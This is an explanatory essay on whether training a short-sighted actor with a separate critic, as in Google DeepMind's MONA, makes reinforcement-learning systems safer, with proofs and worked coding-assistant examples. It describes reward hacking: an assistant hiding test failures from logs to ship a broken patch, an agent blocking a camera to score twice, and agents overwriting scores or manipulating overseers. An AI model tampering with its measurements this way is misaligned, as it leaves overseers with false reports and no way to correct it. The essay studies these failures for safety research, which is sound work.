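# Does separating a myopic actor from its critic still make an AI system safer?

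## Actors, critics and short-sighted training

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer system by letting it act, scoring its actions, and adjusting it to make high-scoring behaviour more common. Many RL systems have two trained parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how well things will go in the long run after a given action or from a given situation. Some AI safety researchers want to make the actor short-sighted, or myopic, by training it only on the score for its present action. Training then never rewards the actor for setting up a later reward that nobody intended. But an actor trained this way does badly at long tasks unless the score accounts for later results, so the critic has to estimate them. Researchers disagree about whether this arrangement makes the system any safer.

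### States, rewards and values

RL divides time into steps. At step $t$, the environment is in a state $s_t$, which includes everything about the situation that affects what happens next. The actor picks an action $a_t$. The environment then returns a number, the reward $r_t$, and moves to a new state. Designers choose what counts as a step, such as one turn of dialogue or one web request. An episode is a sequence of steps that ends in a reset, such as a single game of chess.

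The return is the sum of the present reward and the later ones, with later rewards usually shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1. Ordinary RL trains the actor to maximise the return over the whole episode.

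The actor is the policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state, $V(s)$, is the expected return from starting in that state and following the policy. The Q-value, $Q(s,a)$, is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. A critic is a learned estimate of either $V$ or $Q$. The overseer is the person or process whose judgement supplies or checks the scores.

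Suppose a coding assistant has opened a bug report. It can write a plausible patch at once, which earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Or it can reproduce the bug, which earns nothing now but leads to a state where a proper fix earns 3. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the Q-value of patching is 1 and the Q-value of reproducing the bug is 2.7, provided the assistant then makes the fix.

### One update of an actor-critic learner

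Early in training the critic's estimates are rough. Say it puts the value of "report open" at 1.0 and the value of "bug reproduced" at 2.0, and say the actor mostly patches but this time happens to reproduce the bug. The reward is 0. The learner now compares what the critic expected before the action with what it expects after:

$$\delta = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) = 0 + 0.9 \times 2.0 - 1.0 = 0.8$$

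The quantity $\delta$ is the temporal-difference error, and it does two jobs. It corrects the critic: with a learning rate of 0.1, the value of "report open" rises from 1.0 to 1.08. It also shifts the actor, whose adjustable parameters $\theta$ move by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \beta\, \delta\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $\beta$ sets the size of the shift and the gradient term points in the direction that makes the action just taken more likely. Since $\delta$ is positive, the assistant becomes a little more inclined to reproduce bugs. A negative $\delta$ would have pushed the other way.

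On the next step the assistant makes the fix and receives its reward of 3. The critic had predicted 2.0, so the error is 1.0 and the value of "bug reproduced" rises to 2.1. The next time the assistant reproduces a bug, the look-ahead part of that action's score will be 1.89 instead of 1.8, and over many episodes it climbs towards 2.7. The reward of 3 affects the earlier action only through the critic, whose higher estimate raises that action's score. Abram Demski (2019) explains in *The Credit Assignment Problem* that an action was good if the expected value goes up after it and bad if the expected value goes down.

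### Taking the future out of the actor's score

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, set the two training targets side by side. Ordinary RL looks for the policy that picks the action with the best sum of present reward and expected later value:

$$\pi(s_t) = \arg\max_a \left[ r(s_t,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\, V(s_{t+1}) \right]$$

Myopic optimisation drops the second term:

$$\pi(s_t) = \arg\max_a \; r(s_t,a)$$

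This is the same as setting $\gamma = 0$. Dropping the term is meant to stop what the paper calls multi-step reward hacking, getting high reward through an undesired plan in which at least two steps are jointly needed. For example, a coding assistant might first change the logging so that failures no longer show up and then ship a broken patch. Changing the logs brings no reward by itself, so an actor that gets no credit from later steps isn't trained to do it. The change does not affect undesired behaviour that is rewarded within a single step, such as flattering the user.

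The same cut removes useful preparation. Given only the environment's rewards, the myopic assistant counts a reward of 1 for patching and 0 for reproducing the bug, so more training only makes it more likely to choose wrongly. In Demski's example, an action at time 12 earns a reward at time 32. At $\gamma = 0.95$, an ordinary RL learner credits the action with about 36% of that reward, while a myopic learner credits it with none. Ordinary RL can even do without a critic here, by crediting each reward to all earlier actions and averaging out the noise over many episodes. A myopic actor can't do this because its training rule discards later rewards.

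So someone has to put the future into the present score. If the assistant trains on Q-values in place of raw rewards, the myopic argmax compares 2.7 with 1 and picks the right action. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, is a training method from Google DeepMind that does this with an overseer's forecast:

$$\pi(s_t) = \arg\max_a \left[ r^I(s_t,a) + r^A(s_t,a) \right]$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the non-myopic approval, a score for how useful the overseer expects the action to be. This forecast can be quite rough. In the bug example, any approval above 1 for reproducing the bug is enough, as long as patching gets no approval.

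### Short-sighted training, short-sighted thinking, short episodes

People use "myopia" for all three of these, and they come apart.

Myopic optimisation is a property of the training rule. Demski (2019), in *Defining Myopia*, makes it precise by specifying how much weight the reward at step $i$ should have in the decision at step $n$. Under what he calls absolute myopia, the weight is 1 when $i = n$ and 0 otherwise. In episodic training, the weight is 1 whenever the decision and the reward fall in the same episode. An actor trained by ordinary RL on episodes of 200 steps gets no reward for preparing for the next episode, but at its first step it can still gain by preparing for the 199 later steps. Short episodes amount to myopic optimisation only when each episode lasts a single step.

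A small step count also doesn't guarantee small actions. If one "step" consists of writing and running a whole program, a perfectly myopic actor can do a great deal in that step. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise designers to keep each step safely smaller than the agent would need to have an unacceptably dangerous effect.

A myopic training rule doesn't guarantee that the computation inside the trained system is myopic. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher whose use of the word Demski adopted, described a myopic agent as one that considers only how best to answer the question in front of it, with no regard to long-term consequences. Language models trained to predict one token (roughly, one word) at a time still produce coherent paragraphs, as Farquhar and colleagues point out. *Partial Agency* (Demski, 2019) raises the possibility that a learned system that does its own internal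 optimising could give short-sighted answers throughout training while holding longer-sighted values. Conversely, ordinary RL might leave the coding assistant with only a habit of reproducing bugs first and no internal representation of the payoff.

The safety argument for myopic actors is mostly about the training rule. The rule removes one source of long-range scheming, the reward for it, but does not address what a system might carry over from earlier training.

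### Four kinds of critic

Critics differ in what they learn from and when they operate. An outcome-trained critic, like the one in the worked update, learns from the rewards that followed actions in the environment. A human-labelled critic learns from people's judgements of actions, made without seeing what the actions led to. Developers use a training-time critic only to train the actor, while a run-time critic scores each action when the system is in use. Combining these distinctions gives four cases, and the safety question is different in each.

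| | Outcome-trained | Human-labelled |
|---|---|---|
| **Training-time** | The standard actor-critic learner. Which plans did the rewards favour, and has the actor already learnt them? | An overseer's forecasts used as training scores, as in MONA. Can the actor find actions that look good to the overseer and aren't? |
| **Run-time** | A game-playing program that ranks candidate moves with a learned value estimate. Can anyone tell why it ranks a move highly before the move is made? | An agent that takes whichever action has the highest predicted human rating. Do the predictions hold up on actions that nobody has ever rated? |

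Developers can delete a training-time critic at release without changing the actor's behavior. Repairing that critic later also has no effect unless they retrain the actor. By contrast, both repairs to a run-time critic and faults in it take effect immediately.

The source of the critic's scores matters at least as much. If episodes in which the assistant tampered with the logs ended in high reward, a critic trained on outcomes will learn to score tampering highly, whether or not any person would have approved. A critic trained on human labels can't learn to favour tampering this way, but it inherits people's blind spots. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the grandmaster Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players at first thought it was a blunder, and an overseer predicting its value would have given it a low score.

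The two sources can overlap. An overseer who watches the results before scoring an action is basing the score partly on outcomes. If the overseer plays out the whole episode and adds up the rewards, training on that approval recreates ordinary RL.

### From approval-directed agents to MONA

The idea of leaving foresight to a judge goes back at least to 2014, when the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents. Such an agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each available action after thinking about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano hoped the design's failures would be mild. A careless overseer would get lackluster work from the machine, whereas a machine given a slightly wrong goal might work against its users and hide it. He acknowledged that an approval-directed chess player makes the moves its overseer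 thinks are good, which may not actually be good. He also worried that an agent might use goal-directed reasoning internally to predict the ratings.

Demski's 2019 posts approached the question through learning theory. In *Partial Agency* he compared myopia to a "stop-gradient", which neural-network training uses to block credit from flowing back through one channel while letting it through another. His example was a predictor that could take a small loss on one question to make a later question easier. Standard supervised learning scores each answer separately, so the later gain does not reinforce the earlier sacrifice. RL can reinforce it because it explicitly tracks how actions help across time.

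*The Credit Assignment Problem* then explained why learners keep ending up with two parts. A predictor finds out what it should have predicted by looking at what happened. An actor never sees what its other options would have led to, so it needs a predictor to work out which way to improve. Demski marked this part of the post as conjecture. He also disliked the result, because a system with one part pursuing accuracy and another pursuing utility looked to him like two agents rather than one.

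Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, published a set of arguments against myopic training in 2020. In 2025, the podcast host Daniel Filan raised one of them with David Lindner, a co-author of the MONA paper. The argument is that an overseer who approves an action has to imagine where it leads. If the overseer imagines wrongly, approval can reward a bad long-range plan even though the actor optimises only one step.

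MONA, published in January 2025, turned Christiano's target into a training objective and tested it in three small environments. Lindner told Filan that the method works because training no longer passes future rewards back to the current action. The paper doesn't recommend the method for present systems, which it describes as too weak to justify the likely loss of performance.

### The claim and the counterclaim

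The claim is that separating the actor from the critic makes the system safer because it puts the foresight in the critic, which people can train on human judgement, audit separately, keep from acting, and constrain or replace. The actor also loses what Farquhar and colleagues call a control incentive over later states and rewards, meaning that it could not raise its score by influencing them.

The counterclaim is that an actor and a critic together form an ordinary long-horizon agent. The pair selects actions for their expected long-run return, and a proof in the MONA paper's appendix confirms that, with an ideal critic, the myopic actor's policy is optimal for the long task. On this view, the separation only moves foresight, along with its dangers, from the actor to the critic.

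## When a short-sighted actor with a critic behaves like a long-horizon agent

The counterclaim is at its strongest when it concerns only what the system does. Take an agent that has learnt the best possible policy for a long task through ordinary RL. A myopic actor with the right critic will do equally well, and where each state has a single best action it will make exactly the same choices. The swap also works in reverse: for any scores that an overseer might give a myopic actor, some reward function leads ordinary RL to the same choices. If both statements are true, a short training horizon is no evidence of safety by itself, because the pair can follow any harmful plan that the long-horizon agent would follow. (Whether a pair that acts like an agent also counts as one is a separate question.)

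Demanding more of the system makes the problem worse. Ngo gave the example of a myopic agent that learns to build a rocket in simulation. The agent makes nuts and bolts months in advance, and it learns to make the right ones only if the overseer can already tell which ones the rocket will need. The overseer must therefore have worked out where the agent's actions lead, or the rocket won't get built. Ngo argued that supervision good enough to train a competitive myopic agent involves evaluating long-run consequences anyway.

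### An exact critic makes the short-sighted choice optimal

The proof that a myopic actor can match the best long-horizon policy takes a few lines. Write $V^*(s)$ for the optimal value of a state, the expected return from $s$ under the best possible policy. Optimal values obey the Bellman equation, where $s'$ is the state that follows:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \left[ r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\, V^*(s') \right]$$

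Now suppose the critic supplies the term $\gamma\, \mathbb{E}\, V^*(s')$ exactly, as the approval for each action. The myopic actor picks the action $\pi(s)$ with the highest sum of present reward and approval. That sum is the bracket in the equation, so the actor's choice reaches the maximum:

$$V^*(s) = r(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\, V^*(s')$$

The same holds in the next state and in the one after. Substituting the equation into itself $n$ times gives

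$$V^*(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[ r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{n-1} \right] + \gamma^n\, \mathbb{E}\, V^*(s_n)$$

where the $r_k$ are the rewards that the myopic actor collects. With bounded rewards and $\gamma$ below 1, the last term shrinks to nothing as $n$ grows, and what remains is the myopic actor's own expected return. It equals $V^*(s_0)$, which no policy can beat. The actor only ever compared scores for its present action, and all the looking ahead went into the calculation of $V^*$. Farquhar and colleagues describe the result as an existence proof: MONA can find an optimal policy for any task if the approval is good enough.

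Nobody has $V^*$ for a hard task, so they also prove a theorem that needs less. Let the critic hold $V^\mu$, the expected return when an expert follows her own policy $\mu$ from each state. The expert's usual action is one of the actor's options, so the actor's best score is at least as high as the expert's value:

$$V^\mu(s) \le r(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\, V^\mu(s')$$

The same repeated substitution now gives $V^\mu(s) \le V^\pi(s)$, so the myopic actor does at least as well as the expert from every state. For example, suppose the expert is an engineer who patches every bug as soon as it is reported, but makes a proper fix whenever a colleague hands her a reproduced bug. Her value is 1 for an open report and 3 for a reproduced bug. A myopic actor with these values scores patching at 1 and reproducing the bug at $0.9 \times 3 = 2.7$, so it reproduces the bug and does better than she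 does. Farquhar and colleagues describe imitation of an expert as a zero-step improvement and MONA as a one-step improvement. They expect ordinary RL to collect more reward than either.

Developers can also repeat the step, each time fitting a new critic to the improved actor's returns and training the actor on that critic. This is called policy iteration, and with finitely many states and actions it ends at an optimal policy. A standard actor-critic learner runs a rough version of the same loop. A critic that begins as a model of one engineer's prospects can therefore become $V^*$ if developers keep refitting it to outcomes, in which case its starting point in human expertise gives no lasting protection.

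### From approval back to reward

Ngo's 2020 argument runs in the other direction. Start with any approval function $M(s,a)$ that gives a score to every action in every state. The scores can be wise, foolish or arbitrary. Then define a reward:

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

If the episode ends after the action, there is no next score to subtract. An agent that maximises its long-run return on $R$ will pick the action with the highest $M$ in every state, as a myopic actor trained on $M$ would.

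To see why, recall that an action's optimal Q-value is its reward plus the discounted optimal Q-value of the best next action. Try $M$ as the answer:

$$R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a') = M(s,a)$$

The subtracted term and the added term cancel, so $M$ satisfies the equation. For bounded scores and $\gamma$ below 1, the equation has only one solution, so $M$ is the optimal Q-function for $R$. The subtraction lowers the agent's current reward by the discounted value of the best score available at the next step, so moving to a state where the overseer scores generously brings no net gain.

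Ngo also concluded that the same kinds of planning earn good scores under either regime. He granted that the conversion can be hard to compute. Taking the maximum means checking every action available at the next step, which is impossible when actions vary continuously, like the force a robot applies. He still expected that anyone who could produce good approval scores could find a nearly equivalent reward.

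A reader replied that the equivalence proves too much. If every score $M(s,a)$ is drawn at random, the formula still converts the scores into a reward function that a long-horizon agent would maximise by behaving randomly. Nobody would infer from this that random behaviour is as dangerous as the pursuit of a long-range goal. The reader is right that the existence of a matching reward does not show what the behaviour is like. That depends on how the overseer arrives at the scores, and Rohin Shah, a co-author of the MONA paper, based his defence of myopic training on the size of the errors overseers make. But random scores would not produce competent work, and Ngo was worried about approval good enough to produce it over long periods.

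### Quick, prepare or tamper

A small example shows both directions. The coding assistant again has an open bug report and now has three options, with $\gamma = 0.9$.

- **Quick:** it patches at once, which pays 1 and ends the episode.
- **Prepare:** it reproduces the bug, which pays 0, and then makes a proper fix, which pays 3.
- **Tamper:** it hides failures from the logs, which pays 0, and then ships a broken patch. The clean logs produce a measured reward of 5, but the patch is worth nothing to anyone.

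The table gives the total score behind each first action under six ways of training.

| Training | Quick | Prepare | Tamper | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic actor, environment rewards only | 1 | 0 | 0 | Quick |
| Myopic actor, exact outcome-trained critic | 1 | 2.7 | 4.5 | Tamper |
| Ordinary RL, environment rewards | 1 | 2.7 | 4.5 | Tamper |
| Myopic actor, overseer's scores | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | Prepare |
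| Ordinary RL, overseer's raw scores | 1 | 4.2 | 4.5 | Tamper |
| Ordinary RL, overseer's scores after Ngo's conversion | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | Prepare |

Without a critic, the myopic actor picks quick, as before. An outcome-trained critic includes later rewards in the present score, which makes prepare worth 2.7 and tamper worth $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$, so the actor tampers. Ordinary RL gets the same numbers by adding up the rewards along each path, so it tampers too. The counterclaim is correct here. The critic accurately learnt a faulty measurement, and the actor's short horizon made no difference.

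Suppose an overseer replaces the critic and scores each action as the assistant proposes it. At the first step, she gives *quick* a 1 and *prepare* a cautious 1.5. She gives *tamper* a 0 because she can see that hiding failures is wrong. At the second step, she gives the proper fix a 3. But if the assistant has tampered, the logs look clean, so she mistakenly gives the broken patch a 5.

The myopic actor compares 1, 1.5 and 0 and picks prepare. The 5 plays no part in that comparison. If the assistant started with the logs already changed, it would ship the broken patch and receive the 5, but its training never rewarded it for changing the logs.

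An agent trained with ordinary RL on the same scores maximizes their discounted sum over time. Prepare totals $1.5 + 0.9 \times 3 = 4.2$, and tamper totals $0 + 0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$. The agent tampers because the mistaken score at the second step outweighs the overseer's correct score at the first.

The result depends on the numbers. If the overseer had given prepare its full score of 2.7, ordinary RL would have counted the payoff of the fix twice, for a total of 5.4, and would have chosen prepare by luck. The fooled score would then have to exceed 6 for ordinary RL to choose tampering again.

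Ngo's conversion removes the difference. Quick still earns 1. The reward for prepare becomes $1.5 - 0.9 \times 3 = -1.2$, and for tamper it becomes $0 - 0.9 \times 5 = -4.5$. The second-step rewards of 3 and 5 don't change, since the episode ends there. Over the whole episode, prepare now earns a discounted total of $-1.2 + 2.7 = 1.5$, and tamper earns $-4.5 + 4.5 = 0$. A long-horizon agent trained on these rewards chooses prepare, even though tampering would still fool the overseer at the second step.

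A short horizon is neither necessary nor sufficient for good behaviour here. Good behaviour depends on whether a later, mistaken score can outweigh an earlier, correct one. Training a myopic actor on the overseer's scores prevents this directly, while ordinary RL prevents it only if someone first converts the reward.

There is little practical reason to make this conversion. Developers would need the overseer's score for the best possible next action at every step, and the agent would have to relearn by trial and error which actions the overseer had already scored highly. Ngo himself expected myopic training to do better than the converted RL version, because a myopic learner doesn't have to assign credit across time.

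### Short horizons as an engineering tool

Some RL engineers already exploit the equivalence, with no safety aim in mind. Long horizons are expensive, and the amount of experience a learner needs can grow with the square of the horizon or faster. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, cut the cost by handing the learner a heuristic $h(s)$, a prior guess at $V^*(s)$. A setting $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 determines how much the learner relies on it:

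$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + (1-\lambda)\,\gamma\, \mathbb{E}\, h(s'), \qquad \tilde\gamma = \lambda\gamma$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the heuristic has no effect and the learner faces the original long task. At $\lambda = 0$ the discount factor is zero and the learner accounts for the future only through $h$, so it faces a series of one-step problems, like a myopic actor with a critic. Cheng and colleagues observe that if $h$ equals $V^*$, the agent should be able to find the optimal policy by acting myopically. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this guidance is formally similar to the approval they use.

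In practice, Cheng and colleagues raise $\lambda$ towards 1 during training, so the learner relies on the heuristic early on but ends up optimising the true long-run return. They tested this method on five simulated robot-control tasks with 30 random seeds each. It generally learnt faster than the same algorithm without a heuristic, although the gain on one task was minor and on another it may have settled on a worse solution. On a hopping robot, the best schedule kept $\lambda$ close to 0.95 throughout. These results are good evidence that a critic can supply part of the foresight, but much weaker evidence that developers could rely on it to supply all of it.

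A more recent design, from *Chunking the Critic* (Tian, Celik and Neumann, 2025), keeps the actor short-sighted but extends the critic's horizon. It builds on Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used method for controlling simulated robots. Soft Actor-Critic trains its actor on the critic's score for the current action, plus a bonus for keeping its actions varied. This actor is already myopic by the training-rule definition, yet the method as a whole is a standard way to maximise long-run return.

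Tian and colleagues gave this actor a critic built on a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. The usual critic scores a single state and action. The new one reads a state together with up to 16 actions that followed it, and learns to predict the return after each of those actions. Its training target for the first $i$ actions adds up the rewards that actually arrived and then uses an estimate for everything later:

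$$G^{(i)} = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{i-1} r_{t+i-1} + \gamma^i V(s_{t+i})$$

The actor still looks at the current state and outputs one action at a time.

Tian and colleagues tested the system on 57 simulated control tasks. On one that requires pushing a box to a precise position, with frequent rewards along the way, it succeeded 96.8% of the time, against at most 85% for earlier methods. When the reward depended on the position only at the final step, it succeeded 60% of the time, against 70% for a rival that plans whole trajectories. When they compared critics with the actor's design held fixed, the Transformer critic again performed best. Part of the gain may come from the network itself, since the Transformer critic beat a simpler one even when both evaluated one action at a time.

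The system could not tamper with its reward in any of these tasks. But if tampering raises the reward 16 steps later, a better outcome-trained critic will be better at crediting that increase to the action that led to it.

### Where the equivalence stops

The two proofs show that a myopic actor and ordinary RL have the same optimal policies when their signals match. The signals match if the critic equals the optimal value function of the reward, or if somebody has converted the approval into the corresponding reward. The proofs do not show that the two methods behave the same way when given the same raw scores. In the bug example, the overseer's raw scores led one method to prepare and the other to tamper.

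The equivalence also needs an exact critic. Cheng and colleagues bound what an inexact one can cost. If the heuristic is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal value in every state (after adding whatever constant makes the fit best), then relying on it costs at most

$$\left(\frac{1-\lambda\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)^2 \varepsilon$$

in expected return, even for a learner that solves its shortened task perfectly. At $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 0$ this is 100 times the error. With rewards between 0 and 1 no state is worth more than 10, so at an error of 0.1 the bound allows a total loss. The bound is generous, though. An error of $\varepsilon$ can mislead a fully myopic actor by at most $2\gamma\varepsilon$ at each choice, and over all discounted steps this adds up to $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or 18 times the error.

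Either way, the guarantee depends on the largest error in any state, which Cheng and colleagues say is hard to control when there are many states. The pattern of errors matters too. In a toy problem with ten states in a row, they compared two flawed heuristics at $\lambda = 0.5$. One gave the values of a policy that moved at random, and the other those of a short-sighted policy that earned more from the starting state. Only the random policy's values led the learner to the best policy, because only they rose and fell along the row in the same way as the true values.

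A critic that predicts reward more accurately can make the system less safe. The overseer scores tampering at 0, which is 4.5 too low as a forecast of measured reward, and that error stops the assistant from tampering. A critic that predicted the measured reward perfectly would have recommended tampering. The separation can help only where the critic's scores differ from the reward that ordinary RL would have maximised, and only if they differ in the right direction. Where the measured reward is sound, such differences just make the system worse at its task.

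The proofs also assume full optimisation, and real training stops well short of it. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) uses one of MONA's test environments, a small grid where an agent pushes a box into a hole under a camera and can cheat by blocking the camera and scoring twice. Heath replaced exact approval with classifiers that estimate, from a state and an action, how likely the agent is to end up doing the intended task or cheating. The best run with a learnt overseer never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% in the reference results that Farquhar and colleagues released for exact approval. Heath attributes the low score to too little optimisation, as the run had 1,536 training steps and the original experiments had about a million. An actor that has barely learnt the task would probably not have learnt to cheat either, so the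 absence of cheating in this run is weak evidence of safety.

Looking further ahead does not steadily bring an actor closer to the optimal policy. Farquhar and colleagues construct a three-step problem with two paths, one with rewards of 1, −10 and 100 and the other with rewards of −1, 10 and −100. An actor that looks only at its next reward takes the first path and earns 91 in total, while an actor that looks two steps ahead takes the second and earns −91. They also note that an actor with a limited horizon can carry out a longer reward hack by accident if the first steps happen to score well for other reasons. They consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for such hacks, but do not claim to have ruled it out.

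Finally, Ngo restricted his equivalence to training processes that the agent cannot influence. Suppose an agent finds a way to overwrite its scores at certain later steps. Ordinary RL will then reward it for reaching those steps, while myopic training rewards the overwriting only at the moment it happens, so agents trained in these two ways can behave very differently. Ngo doubted that tampering with the training code would matter much, since an agent is unlikely to discover by accident how to do it. He was more concerned that agents might manipulate human overseers, but suspected that a myopic agent good enough to be useful would be just as prone to this.

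## One agent or two

An actor and a critic might still be two agents even if together they make the same choices as one long-horizon agent, just as a driver and a navigator can take the same route as someone driving alone. This matters because the case for separation relies on being able to audit, constrain, or replace the critic separately from the actor. If the pair is a single agent with a single goal, there may be little to gain from treating them separately. Two groups of researchers have studied this question with causal diagrams. One found two agents in an actor-critic system and the other found one, and both were right about what they tested.

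### Finding agents by experiment

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem. Squares stand for decisions, diamonds for utilities (what the decision-maker tries to maximize) and circles for everything else. An arrow into a square shows what the decision-maker can see, and any other arrow shows a direct effect. Safety researchers use these diagrams to work out what a system has an incentive to influence. If they put a square in the wrong place, they get the incentives wrong.

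In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues proposed an experimental way to place the squares and diamonds. They define an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three cells in a row. The mouse chooses left or right, but a quarter of the time it slips on ice and ends up on the wrong side. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so a mouse that chooses right finds it 70% of the time. If an experimenter instead puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time and lets the mouse learn this over many trials, the mouse starts choosing left, so it is an agent. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

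A further experiment shows that the mouse's position matters to it only as a means to the cheese. If the experimenter hands out cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops adjusting to how slippery the ice is. In general, a variable counts as a utility if the decision rule still responds to changes in how that variable comes about, even after the experimenter has cut off the variable's downstream effects. The response must also vanish once the decision itself has no effects.

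### The critic predicts and the actor follows

Kenton and colleagues applied this test to an actor-critic learner in a one-step problem. The actor picks an action $A$, which affects a state $S$, which determines a reward $R$. The critic issues a list $Q$ of predicted rewards, one for each possible action. The actor's utility is the critic's score for the action taken, and the critic's utility is its accuracy:

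$$Y = Q(A), \qquad W = -(R - Y)^2$$

Suppose an experimenter changes how actions lead to states. The critic's scores change, because the old ones would now be inaccurate. The actor responds to the change only through those scores. If the experimenter holds them fixed, the actor behaves as before, because its utility hasn't changed. The algorithm therefore finds two decisions serving different utilities and labels them as two agents.

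The number of agents depends partly on a convention. Kenton and colleagues assume that decisions reasoned about independently belong to separate agents, and they grant that no experiment could show whether such decisions belong to one agent or several. The experiments do show that the actor and the critic respond to different things.

Demski had also arrived at two agents, starting from learning theory, in *The Credit Assignment Problem*. He argued that a learner seems to need a predictive layer that learns from accuracy alone and is protected from the part that acts. He had in mind the "bucket brigade", an early method for training systems made of many small rules. Successful rules passed their reward back to the rules that had activated them, so parasitic rules accumulated reward by activating useful ones without contributing anything. Demski worried that practical concerns could similarly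 corrupt a predictor if they influenced what it learnt. But keeping the two layers apart left him with what he called "two different consequentialist agents". He found this a strange account of full agency, because an agent that broke free of the division would lose the structure that had made it an agent. He thought the division could be perfectly natural for a system that was only ever partly an agent.

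The convention and Demski's protected layer both depend on the critic being scored on the accuracy of its predictions, which is why it counts as a separate agent. If developers instead rewarded it for what the actor achieves, it could gain by distorting its predictions to steer the actor.

### Christiano's doubt about incentive diagrams

According to Kenton and colleagues, Christiano privately questioned in 2019 whether anyone should trust incentives read off such diagrams. His example was a reasonable-looking drawing of an actor-critic system in which the critic is the only agent and the actor is part of the environment. The standard rule is that an agent has an incentive to control a variable only if that variable lies on a path of arrows from the agent's decision to its utility. In this drawing, the path from the critic's scores to its accuracy passes through neither the state nor the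 reward, so the rule implies that the system isn't trying to influence either. Kenton and colleagues agree that this is wrong, since in any practical sense the system is trying to influence both.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the error to the diagram, which shows only one agent. Their tests would have shown that the actor is an agent too, and the single-agent rule doesn't apply to a diagram with two agents. Correcting the diagram therefore avoids a false answer but leaves the method unable to assess the pair. Kenton and colleagues say that this would require a new incentive concept for several agents, which should capture the influence that actor and critic exert jointly.

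They also offer a coarser diagram with a single decision, a state and a reward, and no critic. In this diagram, the path runs from the decision through the state to the reward, so the expected incentive appears. They call it accurate but less detailed, and do not explain what justifies leaving the critic out.

### When one agent is an accurate summary

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, supply that explanation. They treat a group as a collective agent when viewing its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts what it does. To make this exact, they compare a detailed model that contains every part with a simple model that contains fewer. A map $\tau$ translates outcomes in the detailed model into outcomes in the simple one, and a map $\omega$ does the same for experimental changes. The simple model is a valid abstraction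 if, for every change $y$ that $\omega$ covers,

$$P_{\text{detailed}}\big(\tau(V) \mid \text{change } y\big) = P_{\text{simple}}\big(V^* \mid \text{change } \omega(y)\big)$$

where $V$ and $V^*$ are the variables of the two models. Changing the detailed system and then summarising the result must give the same probabilities as summarising first and making the change in the summary. With no change at all, the two models must also agree. A strong abstraction requires in addition that every change one could make in the simple model corresponds to some possible change in the detailed one.

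Their actor-critic model has two actions and two states. Suppose the coding assistant can make a quick patch or a careful fix, after which the tests either pass or fail. Write $s_a$ for the chance that the tests pass after action $a$, $r_1$ for the chance of a reward if they pass, and $r_0$ for the chance of a reward if they fail. An exact critic gives each action the score

$$Q(a) = s_a r_1 + (1 - s_a)\, r_0$$

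and the actor takes the action with the higher score. But this expression is also the expected reward of the action, so a single agent that maximised reward would choose identically for every setting of the four chances. That is the core of the proof. Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that the one-agent model is a strong abstraction of the pair, and that its one agent has the reward as its utility. This holds even though the actor maximises only its score and the critic only its accuracy.

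A common goal doesn't by itself make the pair one agent. In another of their examples, two players share a single payoff, which is 2 if both choose option 1, 1 if both choose option 0, and nothing if they differ. A single agent controlling both choices would always get the 2, but two separate players can get stuck at option 0 because neither gains by switching alone. The one-agent model is not a valid abstraction of the players if each just makes the best response to the other, but it becomes valid if each chooses on the correct assumption that the other will adapt.

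### Changing the world and changing the critic

In the actor-critic proof, $\omega$ covers changes to the action, to how actions lead to states, and to how states lead to reward. It doesn't cover changes to the critic, because the simple model has no critic to change. The model also assumes the critic is exact for both actions and stays exact after every change to the world.

Suppose a quick patch passes the tests 40% of the time and a careful fix passes 90% of the time, and the assistant is rewarded exactly when the tests pass. If the tests are broken, quick patches always pass, while careful fixes still pass 90% of the time.

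| Situation | Critic's score for quick | Critic's score for careful | The pair chooses | A single reward-maximiser would choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound tests, exact critic | 0.4 | 0.9 | Careful | Careful |
| Broken tests, critic refitted to outcomes | 1.0 | 0.9 | Quick | Quick |
| Broken tests, critic left unchanged | 0.4 | 0.9 | Careful | Quick |
| Sound tests, critic swapped for a faulty one | 0.8 | 0.3 | Quick | Careful |
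| Sound tests, critic right only about the action taken | 0.4 | 0.1 | Quick | Careful |

The one-agent description is correct for the first two rows, which are the strongest cases for the counterclaim. It predicts that a pair with an up-to-date, outcome-trained critic will exploit the broken tests, and making this prediction doesn't require knowing how the pair works inside.

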